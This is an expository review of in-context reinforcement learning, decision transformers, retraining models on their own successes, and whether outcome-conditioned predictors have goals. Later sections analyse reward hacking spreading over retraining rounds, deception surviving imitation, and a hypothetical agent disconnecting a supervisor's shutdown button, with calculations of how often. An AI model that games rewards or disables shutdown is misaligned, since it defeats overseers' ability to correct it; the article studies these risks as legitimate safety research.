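The grid experiments used small networks and very short episodes. Four episodes of Dark Room take 80 steps, while four 1,000-step episodes of a robot task take 4,000. A transformer's attention computation grows with the square of the context length, so the robot task would need about 2,500 times as much. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) repeatedly compresses older steps into a fixed-size memory, and reports results that generally match or exceed those of Algorithm Distillation with much shorter contexts.

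According to *ICR-RL* (2025), which presents a competing method, OmniRL addresses the shortage of training tasks by generating a vast number of artificial ones with random rules and rewards. It trains on histories from several types of policies and works only in environments with discrete states and actions. ICR-RL instead reuses a general regression model that has never been trained on reinforcement learning data.

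*Vintix II* is the broadest test so far. The first Vintix applied Algorithm Distillation to several kinds of control problem at once, and did well on its training tasks but much less well on new ones. For the second, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to DPT and trained a network with 928 million parameters on 709.7 million steps from 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. They held out 46 more tasks. To produce good and bad behavior without using real learning histories, they added varying amounts of noise to a skilled policy's actions. They then labeled each state with the action that the skilled policy would have taken.

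Starting with an empty context on the training tasks, the model improved over episodes in most of the ten domains. In four of them, it already performed close to the skilled policy in the first episode. That looks more like recognizing the task than learning it, since there was almost no time to learn.

On the held-out tasks, Polubarov and colleagues gave the model 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the model then scored 102 in driving, 100 and 92 in two sets of control problems, and 78 in managing building energy use. It beat the first Vintix by 63 points on a set of robot-arm tasks but by only 4 on simulated walking robots with altered bodies or physics. These scores measure how well the model learns from expert demonstrations, which is easier than finding a solution by trial and error. The held-out tasks also came from familiar domains, because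 the model needs separate input and output layers for each type of robot or controller.

More training tasks may not help if they are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studied this in prediction problems without actions or rewards, where the difference between two tasks is an angle. Models trained on many similar tasks did well on those tasks and badly on very different ones. With 2,048 training tasks, they began to handle tasks at 175° once the training range reached about 120°. In reinforcement learning, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a little variety helped agents learn in a series of new task distributions, while a lot made learning there harder.

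### Language models

Language models commonly learn from examples in a prompt, but Laskin and colleagues distinguish this from learning by trial and error, which they found to be much rarer. Good examples already contain the solution, whereas a learner without them has to try actions that may fail. Most published text resembles the expert data more than a learning history, because it records finished work without the failed attempts, so language models might explore poorly for the same reason that Expert Distillation did.

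Researchers are now directly studying whether language models can use rewards to improve. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) cites a study of language models as bandit learners and EVOLvE (2025), a project to evaluate and improve their exploration. There is also indirect evidence on how such models use their context. Chen, Du and colleagues took the idea of comparing present and later predictions from Falck and colleagues (2024), who had found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral violate the same condition. Those models are several generations old, and the finding concerns prediction from examples, so it does not show whether a language model can learn from rewards. GDPT, for instance, earned as much as Thompson sampling despite its failures.

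## Retraining models on their own successes

A transformer that improves in context loses the improvement when its context is cleared, but retraining makes an improvement permanent. The model acts, a person or program labels the outcomes, the model trains on the labeled episodes, and the cycle repeats. Upside-down reinforcement learning was an early version of this loop, and developers now use other versions to train language models and robots.

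### What repeated rounds add

In the A/B example, each round of conditioning on success multiplies the odds of B by four.

| Rounds completed | Odds of B to A | Share of B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 73% |

Each round of retraining needs fresh episodes from the latest policy. In this one-choice problem, guidance weights of 1, 2 and 3 could produce the same policies from the original data. This equivalence doesn't hold in longer tasks, because retraining also changes what happens after an action.

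Suppose the warehouse operators go north or east at the pillar equally often. East succeeds on 40% of trips. North succeeds if and only if the driver then takes the correct turn, which the operators do only 10% of the time. One round of conditioning teaches the model to take the correct turn every time, but also lowers the share of trips north from 50% to 20%, because north rarely succeeded in the operators' data. In the next batch of episodes, north always succeeds, so its share rises to 38% after the second round and 61% after the third. A guidance weight of 2 on the original data would instead lower north's share to 6%.

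### Outcomes have to come from outside

If the A/B model generated 1,000 choices and trained on all of them without labels, about 100 would be B, and the retrained model would still choose B about 10% of the time. The average training update is exactly zero:

**Σ π(a) × ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0**

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that increases π(a). The model generates each action with probability π(a), and the probabilities must always add up to 1, so the changes cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in any single batch, so the policy drifts at random, and a rare action that is missing from one batch may never appear again.

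A model that also predicts outcomes could label its own samples, but it would learn nothing new about the world from them. If it wrongly predicted that A succeeds 90% of the time, training on predicted successes would make it choose A more often, and no real failure would correct the mistake. The loop reliably improves the policy only when the labels contain information from outside the model, such as from the environment, an answer key or a human rater.

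### The link to policy gradients

*Policy gradient* methods change a network's weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, runs the current policy and makes the actions in each episode more likely in proportion to the reward. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, only the successful episodes change the weights. Russo proved that the first training step on a batch of successes goes in the same direction:

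**−∇(imitation loss on successes) = ∇(success rate) / success rate**

We can check this in the A/B example by treating the log-odds of B as the only weight. A small increase in that weight raises the success rate by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054 per unit, and dividing by the success rate of 0.26 gives 0.208. The imitation gradient is B's share of the successes minus its current probability, 0.308 − 0.1, which is also 0.208.

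If the program collects new episodes after every gradient step, success conditioning is therefore REINFORCE, apart from step size. If it takes many steps on the same batch, the model moves toward the success-conditioned policy for that batch and stops there, at 31% B in the first round. Russo points out that the second approach has the practical advantage of using old episodes without a correction. A policy gradient needs one because the episodes come from an older policy, but that older policy defines the success-conditioned policy, so they remain the right data for it. This matters when collecting and labeling episodes costs more than training on them.

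REINFORCE with a yes-or-no reward makes the same update as training a model to predict its own successful actions, so repeated success conditioning is a form of reinforcement learning more than an alternative to it. Training the model to predict only successful actions therefore can't make the method safer than reinforcement learning. A developer can still make the training cautious by running few rounds or keeping human examples in the data.

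### Discarding failures

The simplest way to use the labels is to discard the failures. In STaR, a method from 2022, a language model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Rejection sampling* generates many responses and trains on those with high rewards. Russo describes it as a core part of training language models after pretraining, and notes that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, used the same strategy to stabilize reinforcement learning.

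The success label may not measure what the developer cares about. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 of 100 four-option questions, answers all 40 correctly, and guesses on the other 60. It would guess about 15 of those correctly, so more than a quarter of the 55 responses labeled successful would contain no sound reasoning.

### Keeping failures with a label

A developer can also keep the failures and label them, as a decision transformer does with low returns. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this from the start of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it according to a threshold. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and was given the "good" marker when generating.

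The networks had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. In the toxicity experiment, the scorer's average estimated probability that generated text was toxic fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Markers also gave the best or joint-best trade-off between unwanted content and general ability in all three tasks, which were avoiding toxicity, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide. Discarding low-scoring files beat markers only on style violations. Adding the markers after ordinary pretraining was much less effective against toxicity.

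These results come from small models. The same scorer labeled the training text and graded the output, so the results don't show how much the text improved in ways the scorer did not measure. The experiment also included only one round of training, on text the model had not written.

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) first train a decision transformer on recorded data and fill a buffer with the best recorded episodes. In each round that follows, the model runs an episode with a target of twice the expert return. The program relabels that episode with the return it achieved, puts it in the buffer in place of the oldest one, and trains the model for 300 steps. Training also keeps the actions somewhat random so that the model keeps trying new ones.

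Across eight locomotion datasets, 200,000 steps of new experience raised the online decision transformer's total score by 50 points and implicit Q-learning's by 6. The medium Hopper dataset accounted for 31 of those 50 points, with the score rising from 67.0 to 97.5. Implicit Q-learning had started higher, and its final average of 74.7 was close to the online decision transformer's 75.6. In the smallest AntMaze, the online decision transformer's success rate rose from 53% to 89%.

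Without relabeling, the model soon stopped improving. Retraining made the model harder to steer. Before retraining, the achieved return on Hopper rose with the target until the target reached about 85% of the expert's return. Afterward, it stopped rising once the target passed about 10% of the expert's return. The model had first learned from episodes with a range of returns, but the new episodes it generated were mostly alike.

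### Labeled attempts on physical robots

At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used labels to improve a vision-language-action model through practice. Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with very low values for failed attempts.
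3. The program uses these predictions to label each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold. Operators' corrections always count as positive.
4. The robot's model trains on all the data with these labels, then acts with the positive label.

These labels are more precise than an episode's return, because one episode can contain both good and bad actions. However, they require a value network, which a decision transformer doesn't need. Each round restarts from the pretrained model instead of the latest one, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift.

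Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised completions per hour by 50%. Box assembly got slower after the first round but reached twice its original rate after the second. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time.

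### Comparison with direct reinforcement learning

Amin and colleagues also trained models on RECAP's data with PPO and with *advantage-weighted regression*, which imitates every action but gives more weight to better ones. Both achieved far fewer completions per hour than RECAP. The comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage because it normally learns from fresh episodes, and they had to restrict its updates severely to keep training stable on old ones.

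Simulations with plenty of fresh data give the opposite result. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) found that the online decision transformer performed poorly when its initial data had low returns, and that adding updates from TD3, a value-based method, helped. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) dropped the imitation loss from online training. The table gives their average scores.

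| Initial data | Before retraining | Online decision transformer | With TD3 added | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and medium-replay | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Robot hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Small AntMaze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

The online decision transformer gained little from random data, which contain hardly any good behavior to imitate. On the robot hand, its average fell below its starting level. PPO did well overall but failed completely on one maze and one robot-hand dataset.

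Luo and Zhu had to remove relabeling to make PPO and GRPO work. Both methods compare each action's probability under the new and old policies. Suppose the cart runs with a target of 7 but earns 3. If the program relabels the run with 3, it compares probabilities for a target of 3, although the cart chose its actions with a target of 7. This error makes training unstable.

The better scores required anywhere from several to tens of times as much interaction with the environment, though far fewer gradient updates. The main version of GRPO also resets the simulator to chosen states to compare several continuations, and such resets are rarely possible with a physical robot. A variant that uses a Q-function instead of resets still performed well.

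Direct reinforcement learning therefore has the advantage when experience is easy to collect, and labeled imitation has it when each attempt takes a robot several minutes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise presents RECAP as an alternative for large robot models because methods such as PPO need many samples and can be unstable.

### The case that retraining is safer

There is a safety argument for starting with human demonstrations, conditioning on good outcomes and then retraining in rounds. Demonstrations contain values that the reward leaves out. If no demonstrator knocked over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to knock one over, even if the reward ignores vases. The initial training also avoids risky trial and error. During retraining, new behavior should spread gradually, so people have time to notice it and give negative feedback, and developers can adjust the pace.

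The main concern is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose one episode in a buffer of 10,000 contains a hack that outscores everything else. Conditioning on the top 5% selects 500 episodes, including the hack. A model that always hacked would predict the other 499 badly, so a perfect predictor hacks only 0.2% of the time.

That share is small, but it grows quickly. The table assumes a perfect model, a hack that always outscores ordinary behavior, and a buffer that the program fully replaces each round.

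| Round | Hacks in the latest 10,000 episodes | Share of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 4% |
| 2 | 400 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100% |

Under the 1/q limit, a behavior can become 20 times as common after one round and 8,000 times as common after three. A reviewer who read 100 random episodes would have an 18% chance of seeing a hack after the first round and a 98% chance after the second. This leaves time to intervene, but only if someone checks between rounds and recognizes the hack. *Physical AI* notes that updating in batches allows independent checks before the next update.

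Conditioning on the top half at most doubles a behavior's share per round, so the hack would need about 13 rounds to take over, but useful discoveries would spread just as slowly. Another proposal is to keep half the buffer filled with human episodes. The hack would then spread by a factor of 10 per round instead of 20, but it would still fill the top 5% by the third round because it outscores the human episodes too. To prevent that, the program would have to reserve places for human episodes among the examples it selects.

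The argument also depends on how the program chooses its target. A strong exponential weight can give most of the probability to a single high-scoring hack, and a fixed, very high target can be worse. If the hack is the only recorded episode with that return, a perfect model given that target will repeat the hack every time. Zheng and colleagues tried setting the target at a percentile of the returns in the buffer, which is closer to the cautious version. This performed worse than a fixed target of twice the expert return.

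### Objections to the safety argument

Supporters of the argument accept some of the difficulties. A model may behave unpredictably in situations that no demonstration covers, such as when a cart drifts close to a vase and no example shows how to back away. A harmful action may differ only slightly from a harmless one, as when a true sentence and a lie differ by one word. After enough rounds of retraining, hacking or deception could become typical behavior. The method also requires people who can demonstrate the task safely, and imitation alone does not rule out a model that behaves well during training because it has learned to deceive.

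Critics also doubt that change would be gradual. A large network learns general facts about its environment, so a single hack might change its strategy. Defenders reply that the network learns to behave as in past episodes with a given return, rather than to find the surest way of obtaining that return. They add that the program can calculate the percentile from the buffer instead of leaving it to the network. This reply is right for a perfect model but less reassuring for a real one, whose predictions are likely to be worst where the stated outcome is rare.

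Requesting a moderate return may not prevent hacking either. An agent that controlled its own score could stop at exactly the requested return, while ordinary behavior would often miss it, so conditioning on that return would raise the probability of the hack. A perfect imitator would hack this way only if its training data included hacks that stopped at the target, but a network that generalizes might not need such examples.

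Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether reward hacking emerges more slowly with this kind of retraining than with direct reinforcement learning. One could train with both methods from the same demonstrations in a game with a known scoring bug, such as the one in Qbert that gives unlimited points, and compare how often each exploits the bug when they are equally good at ordinary play. Amin and colleagues' collar experiment shows that retraining can remove a fault that the labels penalize, but a reward hack would be labeled a success.

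## Whether outcome-conditioned predictors have goals

Defenders and critics of retraining disagree, in effect, about whether a network trained on its own successes has a goal. The answer depends partly on what counts as having a goal and partly on whether the question is about the network alone or the whole system that uses it.

### The network, the character and the system

According to the *simulator* view, which was developed for language models, a predictive model can generate the behavior of something with goals without having those goals itself. A model writing a story about a thief and a detective will produce the thief's arrest as readily as the escape. The goals belong to the characters, which the model stops simulating when the text moves on. In a decision transformer, the "character" is whichever operator or program probably produced the actions so far, and the target return helps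 to select it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) cites a version by Shanahan and colleagues in which the model plays a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text.

Supporters of this view also doubt that the network has the goal of predicting well. The essay *janus simulators* points out that a person who had to predict the text of a manuscript might call a librarian at Oxford and ask what it contains, whereas GPT just predicts, however good it gets. One likely reason is that training scores each prediction against a fixed record that the network's output cannot change, so it does not reward the network for making the future easier to predict.

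On the opposing view, the question is about the whole system, so it makes no difference that one component only predicts. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes the decision transformer as a way to turn a language model into an agent that follows evidential decision theory, with a utility function that people supply. A program enters a high target, carries out the predicted action and feeds back the result, and together the program and model tend to produce high returns. "Maximising" is too strong, though, since a perfect return-conditioned model still chooses A in most episodes of the A/B example.

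In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) takes a position between these two. He argues that a language model sometimes forms partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and that these representations influence what it generates. He tested the idea on 10,000 artificial documents of ten statements each. Some authors believed one set of statements, some another, and some both, including the contradictions. The training text had no author labels, but after five statements a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it generated that type of author's text 89% of the time.

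Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is not an agent, because its documents contradict one another, but that it can act like one in a particular context. The authors in this experiment had beliefs but no goals. Andreas also cites a study that comes closer to intentions, in which Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a language model that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a product review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit's value controlled the tone of the generated reviews, though an intention to praise a product is much simpler than a plan.

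### Predicting behavior from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation that compares two explanations of a system's recorded path. One is that the system is a "device", which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs. The other is that it is an "agent", which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The two explanations start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities based on the path.

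In a grid world with four balloons, one system went straight to a balloon, and its path was about 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. Another system, which turned whenever it met a wall, was classified as a device. A third set off toward one balloon and then switched to another, and it was classified as an agent only when the agent explanation allowed changes of goal.

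This criterion doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play go at a high level without searching ahead. A description of its weights would be very long, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A decision transformer with a high target in Breakout meets the criterion for the same reason. If users keep changing the target, an observer has to allow for the goal changing, as with the third system.

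MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a single decision, it is:

**MEG = average of [log π_goal(action | state) − log(1/n)]**

Here n is the number of possible actions, and π_goal is the most random policy that reaches a certain average utility, set at the level that best fits the observed actions. The score therefore measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

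A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random choice. The table shows this signed score for the A/B example, with success as the goal.

| Policy | Share of B | Success rate | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 10% | 26% | −0.37 |
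| Conditioned on failure | 2.7% | 21.6% | −0.57 |
| Conditioned on success | 30.8% | 38.5% | −0.08 |
| After three rounds of retraining | 88% | 73% | +0.32 |
| Always B | 100% | 80% | +0.69 |

Under MEG, the success-conditioned policy is slightly directed *against* success. The baseline is a coin toss, which would succeed 50% of the time. Conditioning started from a behavior policy that strongly preferred the worse action, so the conditioned policy still succeeds less often than a coin toss would. The result also depends on the goal we test for. If users request success and failure equally often, and we test for the goal "produce the requested outcome", the same trained model scores +0.04.

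So whether an observer concludes that an outcome-conditioned predictor has goals depends on which goals they consider, which alternative explanation they compare with, and whether they treat the target as part of the system or as an input. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) draws the same conclusion about agency in general.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A stone is not an agent under this definition because it would fall the same way whatever effects its fall had.

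We can apply the test by swapping the success rates in the A/B example, so that A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. An already trained model still chooses B 30.8% of the time because its weights are fixed. It does not adapt, so on this reading it is not an agent.

The answer changes if we count training as part of the system. Suppose the operators still choose A 90% of the time. In the new records, A accounts for 97.3% of the successes, so a model trained on them and conditioned on success chooses B 2.7% of the time. A behavior clone would still choose B 10% of the time. Conditioning therefore lets the model adapt even when the operators don't, although a clone can inherit adaptation from operators who change their own behavior.

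By this definition, a company that regularly retrains its model on new episodes is running something closer to an agent than a user with a fixed copy is. The disagreement over whether to count retraining is about where to draw the boundary of the system. Models that learn in context are also hard to classify, since the Decision-Pretrained Transformer could work out scrambled controls with its weights fixed. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues offer only a yes-or-no answer, and that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

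### Aiming for a low return

Unlike an agent that maximizes reward, a decision transformer selects actions to match a low return whenever a user enters a low target, because it was trained to predict bad episodes as well as good ones.

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph studied a network small enough to trace how the target return affects its behavior. The task is to cross a grid to a green square while obstacles move at random. Reaching the square gives a reward of up to 1, and hitting a wall or an obstacle gives −1 and ends the episode. With a target of 0.90, the model headed for the square and avoided obstacles. With a target of 0, it avoided both the square and the obstacles until the episode ran out of time. With a target of −1, it still avoided the square but no longer avoided obstacles.

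The network had one layer, made up of two attention heads followed by a small fully connected block. Its only inputs were the current view and the return-to-go. Joseph used *ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its average to see which behavior disappears.

| Component removed | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First attention head | −1 | The model enters the green square when it approaches from above |
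| Second attention head | 0.9 | The model hits obstacles |
| Fully connected block | −1 | The model enters the green square when it approaches from the left |

The return-to-go token pushes the output toward "forward". The second head draws on that token when the square ahead is empty, but when something is in the way it draws on the view instead, which suppresses "forward". Wall avoidance mostly comes directly from how the network encodes the view, so it is present at every target return.

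This looks more like a set of rules linking a return and a view to an action than a single stored goal. Even "avoid the green square" relied on different components depending on the direction of approach. But the network had no memory and the task hardly required any, so the result does not show how larger models work. Joseph calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

One of Joseph's mistakes also shows the risk of inferring goals from behavior alone. Some early models avoided obstacles but also tried to avoid the green square, even though reaching it earned a reward. The input encoded obstacles as 6 and the green square as 8, so the network received similar inputs for both. An observer might have concluded that these models had the goal of avoiding the green square.

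*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, a follow-up by the same researcher, examined MemoryDT, a three-layer model with a context of nine time steps. The model is shown a key or a ball at the start, goes down a corridor, and has to turn toward the matching object at the end. It goes to the matching object when the target is 0.90 and to the other one when the target is 0. Changing the target also greatly changes which earlier tokens an attention head draws on.

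In one of the task's four arrangements, MemoryDT's action probabilities were nearly even at the end of the corridor when the target was high. If it followed its most probable actions, it turned around to look at the first object again and then went to the matching one. With a target of 0, it turned toward the wrong object 88% of the time. The network therefore had information about which object matched and used it to choose the wrong one. Looking back resembles an agent checking its instructions, but MemoryDT may have copied this from the agent that produced its data. The analysis traced information about the first object from the view in which it appears to the point where the model chooses its turn, but has not yet explained the full mechanism.

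Supporters of the agent view can accept all of this. A taxi driver goes to whichever address the passenger names, and is still pursuing a goal on the way there. If a system targets a low return when the user specifies one, that suggests the user supplies the goal, but the system could still be pursuing it.

Some return-conditioned models, such as QT and QCS, tend to choose high-value actions whatever the target. Their weights encode a preference for high returns that would otherwise come from the user's input.

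### Judging an action by someone else's next moves

A return-conditioned model also differs from a planner in how it accounts for its own future actions. The conditioning formula scores an action by what the behavior policy did afterward, even though the model will choose its later actions differently.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

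Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, only a quarter of them go on to play two more, so they win less often than players who start with a heart. A perfect model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Once this model has played a diamond, it always plays two more and wins. Its first choice is based on random players' chance of winning after a diamond, which is lower than its own.

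Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. A larger network or more data of the same kind can't remove it, but a more specific target sometimes can. For example, if starting with a heart always earned half a point and a user requested a full point, every matching episode would start with a diamond.

Retraining weakens the mismatch because the model's own games replace those of the random players:

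| Rounds of conditioning | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |

From the second round on, every player in the data who starts with a diamond goes on to win, so the odds of starting with one double each round. The model now rates its first move by what its own previous-round version would do next. Like Štrupl and colleagues, Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy if the first policy tries every action. Douglas and colleagues' proof covers tasks of fixed length with a yes-or-no reward at the end.

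They measure incoherence by the KL divergence between the conditioned policy and the unconditioned one, summed over states. This measures how much another round of conditioning would change the policy, which includes more than mistaken predictions about future moves. For example, it is 0.16 in the A/B task, which has only one step and so no future moves to mispredict.

Douglas and colleagues also trained a small decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They requested wins against an opponent who moved at random, retrained the model on 10,000 of its own games, and repeated the process. In the new games, the model always moved first. The table gives average scores, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

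| Model | First, win requested | Second, win requested | First, no request | Second, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The model played better, but the measured gap between its conditioned and unconditioned policies did not shrink steadily. When the model moved first, the gap fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues predict that the gap will disappear only in the limit, so the experiment supports their claim about performance more than their explanation of it.

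Retraining also changed how the model played when nobody requested a win. The original model predicted the moves of typical players unless a user requested a win. After retraining on its own attempts to win, it scored 0.77 without a request when it moved first. Its score without a request did not improve when it moved second, presumably because the new games included none in which it moved second. In the situations the new games covered, the model now tried to win by default. Retraining therefore weakens both features that distinguish these models from ordinary agents: they readily aim for poor results, and their choices depend on someone else's future moves.

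### Does the difference matter for safety?

One answer is that whether these predictors have goals matters little, because actions can cause harm whether they come from a goal or from a prediction about someone with a goal. A worker hit by a cart is still injured if the network was only predicting what a careless operator would do. One possible answer in *janus simulators* is that a pure simulator is not worrying, but a simulator further trained to simulate a particular agent is, because that agent may have harmful goals.

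Developers also have reasons not to leave a model as a pure predictor. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to supporting human decisions will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that act and learn for themselves. Online decision transformers and robots improved with practice, which fits this argument. If most useful models go through such training, their properties beforehand may matter little in practice.

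The opposite answer is that two systems can behave alike in tests but differently elsewhere, and knowing how they choose actions helps predict where they will differ. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* gives an example ("corrigible" means not resisting correction or shutdown). A player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. A supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that ends the game with a score of zero, but the player can disconnect the button. An agent that maximizes its average score disconnects it at once, but a decision transformer might not, because even successful players in its training data rarely did.

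If the game is either won or lost, one player in 1,000 disconnected the button, and this changed only the 1% risk of shutdown, then conditioning on a win multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99. This raises the share of players who disconnect from 0.1% to only 0.101%. The model can still learn to play well, because good moves affect the chance of winning much more than the button does.

The protection depends on shutdown being rare. If the supervisor pressed the button in 99% of games, one round of conditioning would raise the share of games in which the model disconnects the button from 0.1% to 9%. Retraining also weakens the protection, and does so faster when shutdown is more likely. It takes almost 700 rounds for the model to disconnect the button half the time if the chance of shutdown is 1%, but only ten if the chance is 50%.

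A commenter on the post raises a harder problem, which is that a user might request a higher score than any in the data. A model that generalizes well could infer that such a score requires disconnecting the button. The post's author replies that an action with a low prior probability may remain unlikely even if the model represents its benefits correctly. Neither cites an experiment, and the conditioning formula can't settle the question because it is undefined for returns that never occur.

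A model that chooses each move as if someone else will make the later ones could also be less likely to carry out harmful plans that need several unusual actions in a row. In a ten-round version of the card game, where only ten diamonds guarantee a win, a model trained on random players would start with a diamond just 0.4% of the time. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately preserve this kind of error in powerful models as a form of oversight. The limit would not apply if the training data included agents that regularly complete the harmful plan and the context or the target identified them. It would also weaken with retraining, and by the ninth round of conditioning the model would start with a diamond half the time. Until then, it would also block useful plans of the same length, which gives developers a reason to train it away.
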